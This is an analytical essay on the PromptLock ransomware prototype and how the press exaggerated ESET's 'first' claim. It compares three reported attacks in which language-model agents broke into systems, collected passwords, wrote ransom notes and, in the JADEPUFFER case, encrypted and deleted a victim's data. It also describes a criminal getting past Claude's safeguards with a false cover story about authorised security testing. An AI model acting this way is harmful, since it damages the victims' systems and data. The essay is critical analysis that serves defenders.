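In a thread on X on the first day, ESET wrote that the sample appeared to be a proof of concept or a work in progress "rather than fully operational malware deployed in the wild". CyberScoop quoted that sentence, but opened its story by saying ESET claimed to have found the first AI-powered ransomware "in the wild". The reporter may only have meant that the sample had turned up outside a laboratory. *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* (Witts, 2025) also attributed the phrase to ESET.

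Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* was less accurate. It left out ESET's view that this was a proof of concept and included a joke that AI had convinced "at least some ransomware operators" to use local models, though nobody had evidence that a ransomware operator was involved. TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* had a headline about why "we should all be worried", but the article called PromptLock a proof of concept and said nobody had seen it used against victims.

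In September, Slashdot made the opposite error, reporting that ESET "thought they'd discovered the first AI-powered ransomware in the wild". Two months later, NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* claimed that ESET had initially mistaken the program for an active threat, though ESET had said on the first day that it was not one.

The complaint has some merit, though. "Work in progress" could also describe malware that a criminal hadn't finished, and ESET called the program a "potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate" in its press release. Someone who read only the release could reasonably conclude that ESET thought criminals had written PromptLock.

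The confusion also got into at least one database, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, whose labels are generated by AI. The monitor's page *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* correctly classes PromptLock as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. But the same page labels a story from the broadcaster eNCA as an actual incident, on the grounds that the ransomware "directly leads to harm". The story is dated 6 September, three days after ESET added its update about NYU.

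### First at what?

PromptLock was not the first malware to call a language model while running. The NYU team's paper mentions an earlier prototype, BlackMamba, as Security Boulevard reported. BlackMamba, a 2023 keylogger (a program that records what someone types), used a model to write its keylogging code as it ran. In July 2025, a month before ESET's discovery, Ukraine's national cyber response team described LameHug, a spying program that used an online model to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. Attackers had already sent it to Ukrainian officials.

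Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a page for security teams that use its software, is therefore wrong to call PromptLock the first known malware of any kind to use generative AI to carry out an attack. ESET claimed only that it was the first known AI-powered ransomware.

PromptLock seems to have been the first known ransomware that called a model while running, though an attacker with a similar tool would have had no reason to announce it. The NYU team made almost the same claim about the same program when it called Ransomware 3.0 "the first threat model and research prototype of LLM-orchestrated ransomware", a line that SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* quotes.

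No criminal is known to have used PromptLock, so it was not the first case of criminals using AI to run an extortion attack. The extortion campaign that Anthropic reported on 27 August 2025 has a much better claim to being the first, and it probably took place around the same time as NYU's experiment.

All of this holds only if a laboratory prototype can count as ransomware. NYU Tandon wrote that PromptLock was "not actual malware but a research prototype". The researchers had no malicious purpose and no victim, and they couldn't have collected a ransom at the placeholder address in the prompt.

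The case for the label is that security companies have to classify files by what they do. A criminal who got PromptLock working could have harmed victims whatever the researchers' intentions, so antivirus companies needed to detect it. The researchers also named their program Ransomware 3.0, and NYU Tandon later called it "AI-powered proof-of-concept ransomware".

I think ESET's claim holds if it means the first known ransomware prototype to call a language model while running. That is still a first, but it is much less frightening than ESET's headline.

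### Three real attacks

The more important question is whether criminals have since done what the prototype was built to demonstrate. Three investigations give the best evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent (a program that lets a model take a series of actions and see the result of each before choosing the next). *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack observed by the cloud security company Sysdig, and its title is Sysdig's name for the attacker. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026), published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, reports on an attack by an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM.

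| Case | What the AI did | What people did | Encryption | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code extortion (Anthropic, August 2025) | Searched for ways in, collected passwords, sorted stolen data, worked out ransom demands and wrote the notes | Wrote standing instructions and directed the campaign | None; the criminal threatened to publish stolen data | Potentially at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services |
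| JADEPUFFER (Clark, July 2026) | Broke in, attacked a second server, encrypted and deleted data, and left a note | Set up the agent and possibly supplied a database password | 1,342 configuration items, with no way to recover them | The unnamed owner of a production database server |
| 3AM (Baciu, November 2026) | Apparently rewrote and retried commands that had failed | Apparently chose each new step | The attacker used an encryptor | A school estate in the UK and other schools connected to it |

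The Claude Code case went beyond the NYU experiment because Claude also helped the criminal break into networks and move through them. The criminal gave Claude a cover story about authorised security testing, much as PromptLock's prompts were framed as questions for a security expert. Anthropic reported demands of $75,000 to $500,000, but wrote elsewhere in the same report that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It did not say whether anybody paid.

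SecurityWeek wrote that the criminal had used Claude Code for everything Ransomware 3.0 was designed to do, which isn't quite right because the criminal did not encrypt anything. Outsiders can't check much of the story. Anthropic had the records of what its model did, but the sample instructions and ransom notes it published are simulations. But a company has little to gain from inventing a crime committed with its own product.

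JADEPUFFER is the closest of the three to what the NYU team had in mind. Clark called it the first documented case of ransomware in which a language model ran the whole operation. The agent got in through a known flaw in a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and then attacked a separate database server. It sent more than 600 pieces of code. When a login failed, it diagnosed the problem and sent a working fix 31 seconds later, which Clark considers too fast for a person. PromptLock had a similar procedure for correcting failed scripts, but JADEPUFFER corrected its errors while attacking a real victim's systems.

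The attack also failed as a ransom scheme, because the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. It then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the data had already been copied to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this.

The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over its history, so the attacker may have controlled it. Clark could not tell which was true. The JADEPUFFER attack destroyed real data, so a strange payment address does not prove that ransomware is unfinished, though it was good evidence in PromptLock's case. PromptLock's author had written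 the address into the prompt, while JADEPUFFER's model may have chosen its address itself.

Clark's phrase "end-to-end" is probably too strong. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions and does not know where the agent got the password for the database server, which a person may have supplied. Clark also writes that the agent responded to "planted" text on the target, which suggests that at least the first server was a decoy set up to observe attackers. If so, Sysdig could observe the agent's commands very well but the victim less well. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* later reported, citing Sysdig, that the AI had also negotiated with the victim. Clark's account includes a ransom note and a contact address but no negotiation.

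In the 3AM case, the evidence for AI is mostly about timing. Baciu found that the attacker took between 40 and 101 seconds before each of nine retries, whether the change was tiny or a complete rewrite, but took minutes to move on to a new task. This is what one would expect if a person chose the tasks and a model dealt with the errors. The attacker also got technical details of a backup product wrong in a way typical of language models.

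Baciu cautioned that Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's own machine, so it could not identify the model or rule out that a person was copying text between a chatbot and the victim's network. He called this the first such case that Bitdefender had investigated, a much safer use of "first" than Sysdig's or ESET's.

### The sceptics

In November 2025, Google described PromptLock and four other malware families that used language models, and announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that all five were harmless and easy to detect. Billy Leonard of Google replied that disclosing such malware early helps defenders.

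Beaumont was right that PromptLock had harmed nobody. He was also right about detection by the time he said it, although antivirus products had missed the program at first. Leonard's answer resembles ESET's reason for publishing, which is a good one, but it doesn't justify exaggerating. If companies describe every experiment as the start of a new era, defenders will find it harder to tell which ones matter.

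In a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article by Rhiannon Williams, Marcus Hutchins, who became famous for stopping the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, called the fear of AI "superhackers" absurd. The techniques used in attacks reported since then mostly support his view. Clark wrote that nothing JADEPUFFER did was novel or sophisticated, and one of the flaws it tried to exploit dated from 2021. Baciu found nothing new in the 3AM attacker's tools either. But an attacker doesn't have to be a superhacker to destroy one of the many neglected databases.

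Hutchins' employer, the security company Expel, also responded to JADEPUFFER. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) accepts that such attacks sound scary but argues that people should look at the bigger picture. Its analyst Aaron Walton told Axios that the possibly invented Bitcoin address and the unrecoverable encryption were questionable details. They suggest that the attacker lacked competence, but the victim still lost the data.

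After the JADEPUFFER report, ZeroFox, another security company, judged that attacking agents were still unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that didn't work. It had seen many criminal chatbots for sale, but no ready-made kits for running an attack with an agent. It expected the next such campaign to come from an unknown or minor group rather than one of the ten biggest. The 3AM affiliate's attack doesn't clearly confirm or contradict this forecast, because the affiliate worked with an established ransomware group but seems to have used AI for only part of the job.

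### Cherepanov's predictions

Apart from the safe prediction that criminals would use AI to create ransomware, Cherepanov's claims have had mixed results.

He said that AI had removed the need for teams of skilled developers. The Claude Code and JADEPUFFER cases partly support this, because in each a lone attacker seems to have done work that might once have taken several people. They are weaker evidence that attackers no longer need skill. The criminal in the first case gave Claude detailed instructions about methods and priorities, which suggests some experience, and nothing is known about the abilities of whoever set up JADEPUFFER. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills "could potentially" do the same, which is plausible, but Sysdig did not observe it.

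There is better evidence that AI makes attacks faster. One example is the 31-second correction. Another is a case, investigated by the security company Sygnia and reported by Axios, in which a lone hacker used AI to carry out an attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks.

The results are less clear on detection, his main technical worry. Claude helped its user disguise malicious programs as legitimate Microsoft tools. But JADEPUFFER's code was full of plain-English comments explaining what the agent was doing and why, which Clark suggested defenders could use to spot such attacks. The 3AM attacker connected the schools' separate networks in a way that Baciu considered rare and easy to watch for. AI may well make attacks harder to detect in future, but in these cases it also left new traces.

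None of the three investigators described a program with fixed prompts like PromptLock's. Criminals seem to have found general-purpose agents more useful. Walton told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models took more expertise and computing power. Cherepanov also told Moonlock that malware like PromptLock was difficult to deploy. Because many hackers use Claude and ChatGPT, AI companies can still cut off some of them, as Anthropic did when it banned the accounts in the Claude Code case. That may not last, since Axios also reported that open-weight models are catching up in hacking ability.

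The general warning has held up better than PromptLock as an example of it. Criminals now use models to run large parts of extortion attacks, and in at least one case the model itself encrypted the data. But their methods differ from PromptLock's, and there is no evidence that any of them learned from it.

### Who benefits from a "first"

Most of the companies making these claims sell protection against the threats they describe. ESET advertised its "AI-native, cloud-first solutions" at the end of its press release about PromptLock. Sysdig recommended the kind of threat detection it sells, and Bitdefender published its report on a site that invites readers to contact its sales experts. Expel, which took a calmer view, also has something to sell. These interests give companies a reason to prefer "first" to "early" and "ransomware" to "prototype", but they don't make the technical findings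 false.

ESET kept using the label after NYU came forward, in both the update to its article and its December 2025 threat report. By then its readers could have known that the program came from a university, but the claim still grew as other sites repeated it. ThreatCluster's *ESET Reports Emergence of AI-Powered Ransomware PromptLock*, a summary of one news story about the threat report, says AI malware is "now actively targeting systems globally". ESET's original press release was still online in July 2026, with no mention of NYU.
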